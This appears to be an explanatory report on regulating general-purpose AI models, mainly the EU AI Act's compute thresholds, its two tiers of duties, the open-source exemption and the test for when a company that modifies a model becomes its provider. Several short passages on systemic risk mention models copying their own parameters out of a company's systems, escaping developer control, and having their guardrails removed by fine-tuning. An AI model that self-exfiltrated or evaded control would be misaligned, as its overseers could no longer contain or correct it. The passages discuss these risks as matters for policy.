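# Regulating general-purpose AI models while promoting innovation

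## What general-purpose models are and why governments regulate them

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many different products. Large language models, which produce text and computer code, are the best-known kind. The same model may power one firm's customer-service chatbot and an unrelated firm's tool for drafting contracts. Few companies develop the most capable models, but many others depend on them.

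Governments want the general-purpose AI industry for its economic potential, and several have also placed legal duties on developers, the companies that train the models. The European Union, South Korea, China, California and some other US states have done so, while the United Kingdom and Japan have not imposed binding duties on models. Typical duties require a developer to document its model, test it for severe risks or report serious incidents. The main dispute is whether such duties slow innovation or support it by making models easier to trust and build on.

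### From developer to user

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, defines a model as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can perform a wide range of tasks competently, and can go into a variety of downstream systems. The definition applies regardless of how the developer sells or releases the model. It excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and have not yet reached the market.

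Companies cannot easily judge whether their models have "significant generality", so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic steps and it can generate language, or images or video from text. However, a model that can only transcribe speech does not count, even if its training took 10^24 steps, and a smaller model with unusually broad abilities does.

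A model on its own is of little use to most people. It consists of parameters, often billions of them, which are numbers adjusted during training. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the two usual stages of making a model. In pre-training, the developer feeds it an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters until the model predicts the next word well. In post-training, the developer tunes the model to follow instructions, suit human preferences and do better at particular skills such as coding.

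The developer then supplies the model to others. Recital 97 of the AI Act (recitals explain the legislators' reasons) lists several ways to do this, including software libraries, downloads, physical copies and application programming interfaces (APIs). Through an API, a customer's software sends requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. A downstream company, which builds products on someone else's model, adds an interface and instructions, and sometimes fine-tunes the model by training it further on its own examples. The result is, in EU terms, an AI system. The European Commission explains that an AI agent, for instance, typically contains a general-purpose model plus some form of interface. Large developers also sell their own finished products, so they supply both models and systems.

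Companies further down this chain know less about the model. A downstream company that uses a model through an API sees only what it sends and what comes back. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters, the company also has the parameters, but it cannot work out from them what the training text contained or which tests the developer ran.

### Training compute

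Laws that single out the largest models need a measure of size, and the usual one is training compute: the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that went into training. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, each a word or part of one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, explains the factor of six. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, essentially a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error and takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about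 six.

Developers seldom publish the figures the formula needs, but Meta did for the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. It is nearly four times the EU's threshold for stricter duties, 10^25 FLOP, and well below the 10^26 threshold in California's law. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly 120 times less than Meta's model four years later.

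Because the formula multiplies a model's size by the amount of training data, a small model can require more training compute than a larger one. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another model had six times as many parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, and used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

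For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for any one token, N counts only the active parameters, a convention that *UberWeb* (2026) still follows. The formula also leaves out some of the computation that long training texts require. For Meta's model, Erben and colleagues' detailed count is 4.06 × 10^25 operations, about 6% above the simple estimate. A developer can also start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Both methods estimate the amount of arithmetic used in training, and how well that amount indicates what a model can do is disputed.

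### The case for mandatory duties

Developers have reasons to make their models safe, because customers abandon bad products and sue when they are injured. The argument for legal duties begins with cases where these incentives fail.

Market incentives work poorly when the person harmed is not a customer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives everyday examples, such as people whose data a firm scraped for training, or someone whom a system has profiled wrongly and who may never learn why. Economists call such costs externalities. The recitals of the EU AI Act list graver cases, such as models that make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, or that help attackers find and exploit software flaws. The victims of a cyberattack may never have heard of the model used in it. A developer pays the full cost of its precautions but receives only part of the benefit,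 so left to itself it will take too few.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that where the harm to outsiders is large and hard to observe, disclosure alone will not restore the developer's incentive, and liability rules must do so. A law that only requires developers to publish documents therefore only partly addresses third-party harm, and is better suited to the next problem.

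Downstream companies cannot inspect the model they buy. The economist George Akerlof described the consequence in 1970 using the example of used cars. When buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, they will not pay extra for good ones, and sellers stop supplying them. A developer that tests its model thoroughly likewise struggles to prove it. Audits and certified documentation help because a careless company would find them expensive to fake. EU legislators also wanted developers to share information because a company that puts a model into, say, a medical product has its own legal duties, which it cannot meet without knowing the model's abilities and limits. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must therefore disclose the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, instructions for integration and information about the training data.

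Duties on the developer can also save money overall, because one test by the developer may replace many by the companies that build on its model. In a hypothetical case, 400 companies build on one model, and each would spend €50,000 finding out whether it reveals personal data from its training text. Together they would spend €20 million, mostly to learn the same thing. If the developer instead runs one thorough test for €2 million and shares the results, and each company spends €5,000 checking its own product, the total is €4 million. On these figures, the developer's test saves money only if at least 45 companies use the model.

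A law can be necessary even when everyone stands to save money from the test, because of the problem Akerlof described. A developer could run the test voluntarily and include the cost in its price, but customers who cannot judge a test do not know what it is worth to them, and a competitor that tested badly can make the same assurances. A common legal standard gives customers something to compare.

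Another argument for regulation is that it could encourage adoption across the whole market. EU legislators wrote in the recitals of the AI Act that the law should build trust and so promote the uptake of AI. The Act's opening article still lists both uptake and protection as aims in the July 2026 text, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces. The mechanism is plausible, since a hospital or bank that fears being blamed for a model's failures may prefer not to buy it. But the recitals offer no evidence for the link between rules, trust and adoption, and rules that people regard as box-ticking may not build trust.

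The legislators' other argument was that one law would cost companies less to follow than many. Some member states were already exploring national AI rules, and diverging laws would have split the EU's single market and left companies unsure which rules applied to them. This is a sound argument for uniformity, but an EU-wide decision to impose no duties would be equally uniform. The argument is strong only if member states would otherwise adopt different rules.

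### Objections and replies

The most familiar objection is that regulation burdens small companies more than large ones, relative to their size. Lawyers, evaluators and documentation cost much the same whether a company has fifty employees or fifty thousand. The €2 million test in the example above would take 0.02% of a year's revenue from a developer that earns €10 billion and 20% from one that earns €10 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in the matter because it invests in start-ups, argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that burdens on building models give a further advantage to large companies, which already have money, talent and familiarity with regulators. Consumers would then have fewer models to choose from.

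Lawmakers can address much of this concern by exempting small companies. Erben and colleagues point out that a high compute threshold applies to the developers with the most resources, because compute is expensive. A revenue threshold targets them directly. The AI Act's recitals also call for simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies. These exemptions don't remove the cost for a challenger that has raised enough money to train a very large model but has little revenue yet, which is the competitor that incumbents have most reason to fear. They also don't stop a large developer from passing its costs on to small customers.

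Others object that the rules come too early. Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* discusses the argument that nobody yet knows what exactly is being regulated, so the best rule for now may be none. Even Erben and colleagues, who advocate compute thresholds, concede that the relationship between a model's capabilities and the risk it poses to society "remains poorly understood". A rule based on a wrong guess could make companies spend heavily on the wrong precautions, and such rules are hard to repeal.

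The reply is that some duties are worth having because the risks are uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal in which the early purpose of regulation is to let policymakers and the public understand the nature and size of the risks from the most advanced AI development. Duties to report incidents and disclose test results cost less than design rules and produce the evidence that later rules would need. The argument is much weaker for duties to prevent harm, because a regulator has to know what works to set them.

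There may also be a limit to how well any early law can work. In *Regulation Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models*, Gaske (2023) adapted an idea from financial regulation to argue that a regulator can give priority to only two of three aims: promoting innovation, reducing systemic risk and setting clear requirements. On this view, flexible standards that keep pace with the technology reduce legal certainty. If Gaske is right, lawmakers had to choose among these aims, and part of the complaint about vague AI rules is about their decision to put the other two ahead of clarity.

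### Regulating uses instead of models

Other critics accept regulation but think it should cover applications rather than models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, argued this during the negotiations over the AI Act, in a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2023). He compared language models, which he said have no set use of their own, to the programming language C. The law bans malware that criminals write in C, but not C itself. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning pioneer with investments in AI start-ups, similarly holds that safety depends on the application, according to Computing and Society. The same model may be harmless when it recommends clothes but dangerous when it recommends drug doses. Tech Policy Press' *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* adds that designing a model well cannot guarantee safety in every later use or settle whether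 a given application should exist at all, and that requiring it would burden models that people use only for trivial things.

One weakness of the comparison with C is that a programming language contributes no knowledge to the malware, whereas a capable model may supply skill the attacker lacks. A model is also a commercial product in its own right. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act*, written when France, Germany and Italy proposed to exempt such models, pointed out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to theirs. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's Imperative to Shape a Safe AI Future* compares regulating only applications to inspecting a building's rooms while ignoring its design.

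For some hazards there may be no application to regulate. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, called chasing each new use a losing game of whac-a-mole. The witness said the model itself is the source of the most extreme risks, and wanted application-level rules for the rest. Laws against misuse also work only if the threat of punishment deters offenders or the police can catch them before the damage is done, and neither condition holds for a model that acts outside its operator's control.

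The writer Zvi Mowshowitz also defends regulating models on grounds of liberty. He argues that regulating use means checking on everyone's use of everything, while the developer alone can deal with rules on models, leaving everyone else free. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes him and calls this "a serious misunderstanding". His view does seem too hopeful, because medical and employment law will still apply after a developer has tested its model, so users are likely to face both kinds of rule.

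The most precise response to the proposal to regulate uses of AI rather than models comes from economic theory. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that starts a product and a downstream company that finishes it. In the simplest version, only safety matters. The developer brings the product to safety level d, and the downstream company raises it to a final level f. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety improvement it makes, and the two share revenue that grows with f. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company.

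Invented numbers show the mechanism. Let the product earn 4 for each unit of final safety, split equally, and let each company's cost be exactly the square of its own improvement. Then:

developer's profit = 2f − d²

downstream company's profit = 2f − (f − d)²

Without any rule, each company improves safety by 1, because further effort would cost it more than its half of the resulting revenue. Final safety is 2. If the regulator requires only the downstream company to reach 1.6, the rule can lower safety even though the product already exceeds that level. The developer can now do nothing and rely on the downstream company to reach 1.6 alone. The developer loses 0.8 in revenue but saves 1 in cost, so it comes out ahead.

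| Rule | Developer's level (d) | Final safety (f) | Developer's profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Downstream minimum of 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Minimums of 1.25 (developer) and 2.5 (downstream) | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

A weak rule on uses has made the product less safe and moved profit from the downstream company to the developer. Fast Company Middle East compares this to food suppliers relaxing their quality controls because the law makes every restaurant inspect what it serves. The last row shows the opposite case. Each company's effort also earns money for the other, so both normally do too little. Two well-chosen minimums commit them to more effort, and both gain.

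A rule on the downstream company alone does not always backfire. A strict enough rule raises safety. With a minimum of 2.5, the product reaches 2.5, though the developer does just enough to keep its customer in business and takes nearly all the profit. This example holds the revenue split fixed, while Laufer and colleagues also let the companies bargain over it. A rule can backfire only if the developer would have invested something in safety without it. A developer that neglects a hazard completely, as the argument about third-party harm implies some will, has no effort to withdraw. In the paper's numerical example, which includes both safety and performance and three downstream companies, a downstream-only rule lowered safety for two of the three.

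Upstream duties are still not sufficient on their own. Laufer and colleagues warn that regulating only developers could let companies that use a model recklessly avoid responsibility, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) treats modification by downstream companies as a separate source of risk. Its recommendations begin with voluntary guidance for those companies and binding rules for upstream developers. The case for duties on models is strongest for hazards that carry over into every product built on the model, and for information that only the developer has. For a hazard that arises in one kind of use, such as a bad dosing recommendation, Ng's position is still the better starting point.

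### How a law decides whom it covers

Lawmakers who accept any of these arguments must still define which models or companies to regulate. They have six main ways to do this, and often combine them.

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps that went into training the model.
- Tested capability is what the model can actually do, as shown by its results on standard benchmarks or on tests for particular hazards.
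- Company revenue measures the size of the developer, and with it the means to bear the cost of compliance.
- The number of users measures reach, meaning how many people or businesses a failure could affect.
- Public availability turns on whether people outside the company can use the model or a service built on it.
- Designation is a regulator's decision to name a particular model, usually after weighing several of the other measures.

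Compute, revenue, capability and user numbers become known at different times. A developer already knows its revenue and can estimate compute while planning a training run. Capability can be tested only once the model exists, and user numbers are available only after release, when an open-weight model can no longer be recalled. EU legislators built their system around this sequence, with a compute threshold that applies early and a power to designate models that prove more important than expected from their compute.

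The Carnegie Endowment's proposal would base regulation on the company rather than the model, so that duties apply to large frontier developers whatever they are training. This avoids having to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. However, a small company with a dangerous model could escape these duties unless the law covers it in some other way.

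## The EU AI Act's two tiers of duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act combines several of these measures in two tiers of duties. Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it and have a copyright policy. If the model is among the most capable, the company must also test it for severe risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and these duties began to apply a year later. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

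### How models entered the Act

The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, did not mention general-purpose models. It sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few, setting detailed requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as policing and hiring, and requiring little or nothing of the rest. A model with no set use fits badly into such a scheme. According to *AI Act: Political Agreement Reached*, the text changed significantly on 14 June 2023 in reaction to the growing use of generative AI. In *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023), Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, similarly explained that large models had become prominent during the negotiations and that consumer products that did not exist in 2019 had quickly gained a vast number of users.

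By autumn 2023 negotiators from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, were trying to agree on a final text. Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models, then the usual term for what the Act calls general-purpose models. Spain, which chaired the Council, favoured a graded approach with stricter rules for the highest-impact models. On 10 November France, Germany and Italy strongly opposed Parliament's approach and the talks stalled, as Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* recounts.

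Eight days later the three governments circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). Like Arthur Mensch of Mistral, they argued that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They opposed a two-tier system for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Each developer would have to publish a model card covering details such as the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations and the results of bias studies and security tests. Companies could report a developer's breaches to a new AI governance body. There would be no sanctions at first. They could be introduced only after an impact assessment, and only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules over an observation period and failed to correct the problem.

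The governments argued that the rules should allow European companies to emerge in the global race for AI. France and Germany each had a candidate, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, replied that the governments were bowing to industry claims and that "innovation versus regulation" was a false choice, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). The proposal's one binding element, the model card, had no penalty behind it, so careless developers had little reason to do more than they would have done anyway. Parliament wanted the law to address that carelessness.

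Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* described the joint paper as a U-turn that made a graded compromise less likely. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had already considered leaving foundation models out of the text and settling the details in later measures, but said that "delegating is not the desired scenario". The negotiators provisionally settled the question in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* describes the result as close to a compromise the Commission had proposed between Spain's graded rules and the three governments' codes of conduct. The negotiators agreed on the whole Act on 8 December.

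The three governments lost on their main point, since the Act has binding duties and two tiers, but it keeps some of their ideas. The documentation that every provider must keep covers much of what they wanted on a model card, and providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Parliament's own account of the deal, its members insisted on this option for the most powerful models, although the code looks like a concession to the three governments.

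Policymakers admit that they developed the rules for models hastily in the last weeks of the talks, according to MLex's *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down*, and an official who helped to draft the text spoke of "many 'Easter eggs'" hidden in it. The haste left at least one important question, what happens when another company modifies a model, without a clear answer in the Act's articles. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, credit the EU with moving from reacting to technology to anticipating it, but doubt whether the rules are enforceable and will last. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to simplify its implementation but left the core articles on classification and first-tier duties unchanged.

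### The reasons the legislators gave

The Act's statement of purpose in Article 1 begins with "to improve the functioning of the internal market", followed by the aims of uptake and protection mentioned earlier, and ends with support for innovation. The market comes first partly because the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and this Act relies mainly on the power to make rules for the internal market.

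The recitals give separate reasons for the two tiers. For the first, Recital 101 states that providers of general-purpose models "have a particular role and responsibility along the AI value chain" because of the information problem described in the previous section, which arises with small models as well as large ones.

The second tier of duties addresses dangers that Recital 110 lists at length. Besides weapons and cyberattacks, the list includes major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, models that copy themselves or train other models, discriminatory content, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. These hazards differ widely in scale and in how a developer would test for them. Developers routinely test for bias, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model could escape its developer's control. The list is so broad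 that later guidance on which risks to assess was almost unavoidable.

### Duties for every provider

Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, sets four main duties for every provider of a general-purpose model.

First, the provider must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. According to the European Commission, the documentation also covers the model's architecture, its data, and the computing resources and energy used. The provider doesn't file or publish the documentation, but must give it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, on request. National authorities that need the information also request it through the AI Office.

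The provider must also give downstream companies a separate set of documents without waiting for a request, though it may protect its trade secrets. Providers and downstream companies are likely to disagree about how much can be withheld on that ground. Downstream companies that think a provider has broken the rules can complain to the Commission through a channel it opened in July 2026 (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

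The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Since 2019, that law has allowed companies to copy protected works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right. Providers must therefore be able to detect and respect these reservations. Recital 106, in the text that the Council of the EU adopted, extends this duty to every provider on the EU market, wherever the training took place. The stated aim is to prevent companies from gaining an advantage in Europe by training their models somewhere with laxer copyright rules. A recital cannot settle the harder legal question of whether the EU can in effect apply its copyright standards to copying done in another country.

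Finally, the provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office. Under Recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for example by listing the main datasets and describing the other sources in a narrative. The AI Office will check that the summary exists but will not go through the training data work by work. A photographer might learn from the summary that a developer used a particular image collection, and could start an enquiry on that basis. The summary would not be enough to win a lawsuit, because it would not show whether the developer used a particular photograph.

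Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Recital 109, which calls for simpler compliance for smaller companies, also excludes from the duties people who develop or use models for non-professional purposes or scientific research.

### Duties for the most capable models

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on those models.

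The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model behave dangerously or to get around its safeguards. Under Recital 114, this evaluation should take place in particular before the model first reaches the market. Either the company's own staff or independent outsiders may do it, so the Act does not require an independent test in every case.

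The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release and use. The European Commission interprets this duty as lasting for the model's whole life, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. It considers that life to begin with the large pre-training run, and it treats whatever the same provider later does to the model as part of the same model. A version that the provider fine-tunes from the old one therefore does not count as a new model. This is one way to address the difficulty that led the Carnegie Endowment to propose regulating companies instead.

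The provider must document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches among these incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems.

The last duty is cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. Recital 115 mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests measures such as securing the parameters and controlling who can enter the building or log in to the servers. This duty also protects the rest of the regime, because a thief who copies a model's parameters can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

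### Which models and companies are covered

The legislators suggested in the recitals that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission set an indicator of 10^23 FLOP, because a model of about that size typically takes around that much compute to train. The Commission had first proposed a lower figure, but raised it after a public consultation because it decided that the smaller models among its original examples were non-commercial research projects and did not represent the models the Act was meant for.

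The indicator also depends on the kind of output. The Commission reasons that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason more than any other kind of output does. A model trained only to play chess or forecast the weather does not meet the indicator, nor does one that only composes music, even if the music includes sung lyrics.

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. If a developer uploads a model to another company's online repository, the developer is the provider, not the company that runs the repository. Releasing a chatbot or phone app that contains the model also counts as placing the model on the market.

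A foreign developer can avoid the Act's duties for general-purpose models by clearly prohibiting distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another company still builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the model's provider and takes on all the duties. This is a serious risk for a European start-up, which would have to document the training of a model it did not train.

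The Act's reach is uncertain for a powerful model that its developer uses internally but never sells or builds into a service. Besides the exclusion for research models, Recital 97 exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it cannot create a duty by itself.

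### Crossing the 10^25 line

Under Article 51, a model enters the stricter tier if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The Commission must change this threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the figure as under review.

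Under Recital 111, computation counts towards the 10^25 threshold if it is for activities meant to make the model more capable before its release, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer generates 100 synthetic training examples, keeps the best ten and does not publish the data, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude compute for safety tests and for failed experiments whose only result was what the staff learned.

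Suppose that a company plans to spend 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data, 1.5 × 10^24 on fine-tuning and 0.5 × 10^24 on safety tests. Pre-training alone would leave the model below the line. The total that counts is:

(8 + 1.5 + 1.5) × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The tests don't count toward the threshold, but the model is still in the stricter tier. Excluding them is sensible, because otherwise a company near the threshold could avoid the additional duties by testing less.

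Article 52 requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. Since developers allocate computing resources well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run starts. The company in the example would therefore have to notify the Commission before the model exists. An estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a company that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 could actually be at 1.17 × 10^25, above the line. Under the guidelines, companies below the line should keep monitoring their compute use throughout the model's life.

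Early notice is most useful for open-weight models because measures to comply with the Act may be harder to put in place after release (Recital 112).

### Contesting the classification

A provider can use its notification to argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard rises as the leading models improve, so a model of a given ability becomes easier to exclude over time.

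The burden of proof is on the provider. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's size, data and training methods. It will accept only arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, and will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have a better chance than one at 3 × 10^25.

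Even a careful provider cannot avoid the stricter tier of duties by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model that is safe only because of mitigations still presents the risk, and the provider has to keep those mitigations working. This seems right, because users may find a way around safeguards such as refusals to answer dangerous questions.

The stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, the provider sees a draft of the decision and has a right to respond. If the Commission accepts them, the stricter duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

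### Designation

Some models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP may still be important. One example is a small model trained by distillation, which means it learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The small model can gain some of the larger model's abilities and stay below the threshold, because the guidelines do not count the compute used to train the larger model.

For such cases the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. It must apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Recital 111 gives examples: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business customers and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use. A model of moderate ability might qualify solely because it has a huge number of users.

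The provider of a designated model takes on the stricter duties when the Commission informs it of the designation. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it when the model crossed the compute threshold. The duties then apply retroactively from that point, and the provider risks a fine.

A provider whose model was designated under Annex XIII may ask for a reassessment six months after the decision, but it needs new and objective reasons that have arisen since then. Article 52 has no such procedure for a model that entered the tier because of its compute, although that model also falls behind as the leading models improve. Its provider can present arguments with the notification, but the article does not mention a later opportunity. The omission looks like one of the gaps left by the hurried drafting.

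### The open-source exemption

Two provisions do the most to protect innovation. The first exempts providers of some open-weight models from part of the first tier, namely the duties to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to downstream companies and appoint an EU representative. In Recital 102, the legislators reasoned that open models contribute to research and growth, and that they are already fairly transparent if the provider publishes the parameters along with information on the model's architecture and use.

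Published parameters reveal little about the training data, so providers of openly licensed models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content. They lose the exemption entirely if their model has systemic risk. Meta's largest Llama 3 model is presumed to have systemic risk, so an open licence would not by itself exempt a model like it from any of the duties.

Many models that people call open would not qualify either. The Act requires a licence under which anyone can access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission excludes licences that:

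- allow only research or non-commercial use
- forbid users to pass the model on
- require a separate licence above a certain number of users
- require a separate commercial licence for particular uses

It does accept narrow restrictions for safety, provided that they are proportionate and don't single out particular groups.

The provider must not make money from access to the model, and the Commission interprets this broadly. Hosting the model exclusively on a website with advertisements counts as monetisation, and so does requiring users' personal data for access, unless the data is used strictly for security. Selling optional support or a premium version is allowed as long as the basic model stays free. Start-ups can therefore still follow the common strategy of giving away a model and charging for services around it.

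The exemption disadvantages downstream companies. A firm that builds a medical product on an exempt model gets the parameters and a public description of the model's abilities and limits, but has no right to the fuller documentation that a closed provider would have to provide. The legislators evidently judged that an unpaid developer would stop publishing rather than write the documents, which is probably true for small projects.

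### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

The other provision concerns companies that fine-tune someone else's model. If each of them became a provider, thousands of small firms would have the duties of a model developer. The Act does not say when modifying a model makes a company a provider, so the European Commission has supplied a test. The company normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

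For an original model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the line is:

(3 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 10^25 FLOP

If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that modifies it becomes a provider when its further training uses more than a third of that amount, or 10^25 FLOP. A company that uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP remains a downstream company, while one that uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider. The cutoff in this example equals the general threshold for systemic risk only by coincidence. For an original model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, it would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

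Ordinary fine-tuning falls far short of the threshold of one-third of the original training compute. Because fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, reaching the threshold would take about a third as much text as the original training, or 5.2 trillion tokens for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. A firm that fine-tuned that model on a billion tokens of its own documents would use about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/5,000 of the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and calls it primarily forward-looking.

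The relative threshold also treats large and small models alike. Fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would have covered modest changes to large models and missed drastic changes to small ones.

The test becomes much stricter when a company does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, which will be common because developers seldom publish the figure. The company must then use a third of the relevant general threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The company in the example, which used 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the model, would now be a provider for the same work because its supplier did not disclose the original compute and it could not estimate the figure.

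A new provider's duties depend on the original model's tier. If the original is in the first tier, the duties cover only the modification, so the new provider documents what it changed and which data it added. According to the European Commission, this limit is meant to support innovation. If the original has systemic risk, the modified model is also in the stricter tier, and its new provider must notify the Commission and carry out the evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security measures required by Article 55.

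Compute is a weak guide to how dangerous a modification is. Under Recital 110, the potential to remove a model's guardrails affects systemic risk, and training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission's reasoning implies that the original provider has to anticipate such smaller changes in its risk assessment. That is workable for a model behind an API, where the provider can see and block a customer's fine-tuning, but the provider of an open-weight model can only anticipate the change before release.

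### What is law and what is guidance

Providers must follow the Act's articles, but the July 2025 guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of those articles and do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The main questions are divided between the Act and the guidelines as follows.

| Question | The Act (binding) | Commission guidelines (not binding) |
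|---|---|---|
| Is the model general-purpose? | It has "significant generality" and can do a wide range of tasks | More than 10^23 FLOP, with output in language, or images or video from text |
| Does it have systemic risk? | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Which compute counts, the 30% margin, and which arguments can rebut the presumption |
| Does the open-source exemption apply? | Free and open-source licence, public parameters, no systemic risk | Which licence terms and sources of income end the exemption |
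| Is a company that modifies a model its provider? | No test in the articles | More than a third of the original compute |

In practice, a provider would be unwise to ignore the guidelines, because only the Commission enforces these duties and it has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A company that disagrees could go to the Court, but few start-ups can afford to. The guidelines do make the rules more predictable for small companies by giving them numbers to check.

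The three rules differ in how easily they can be changed. Removing the open-source exemption would take a new law. Changing the 10^25 threshold takes a delegated act, which the Commission adopts and Parliament or the Council can block. The one-third rule, the protection that matters most to companies that fine-tune other people's models, is the least secure because the Commission can amend or withdraw it by itself.

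## Whether the EU should raise its compute threshold

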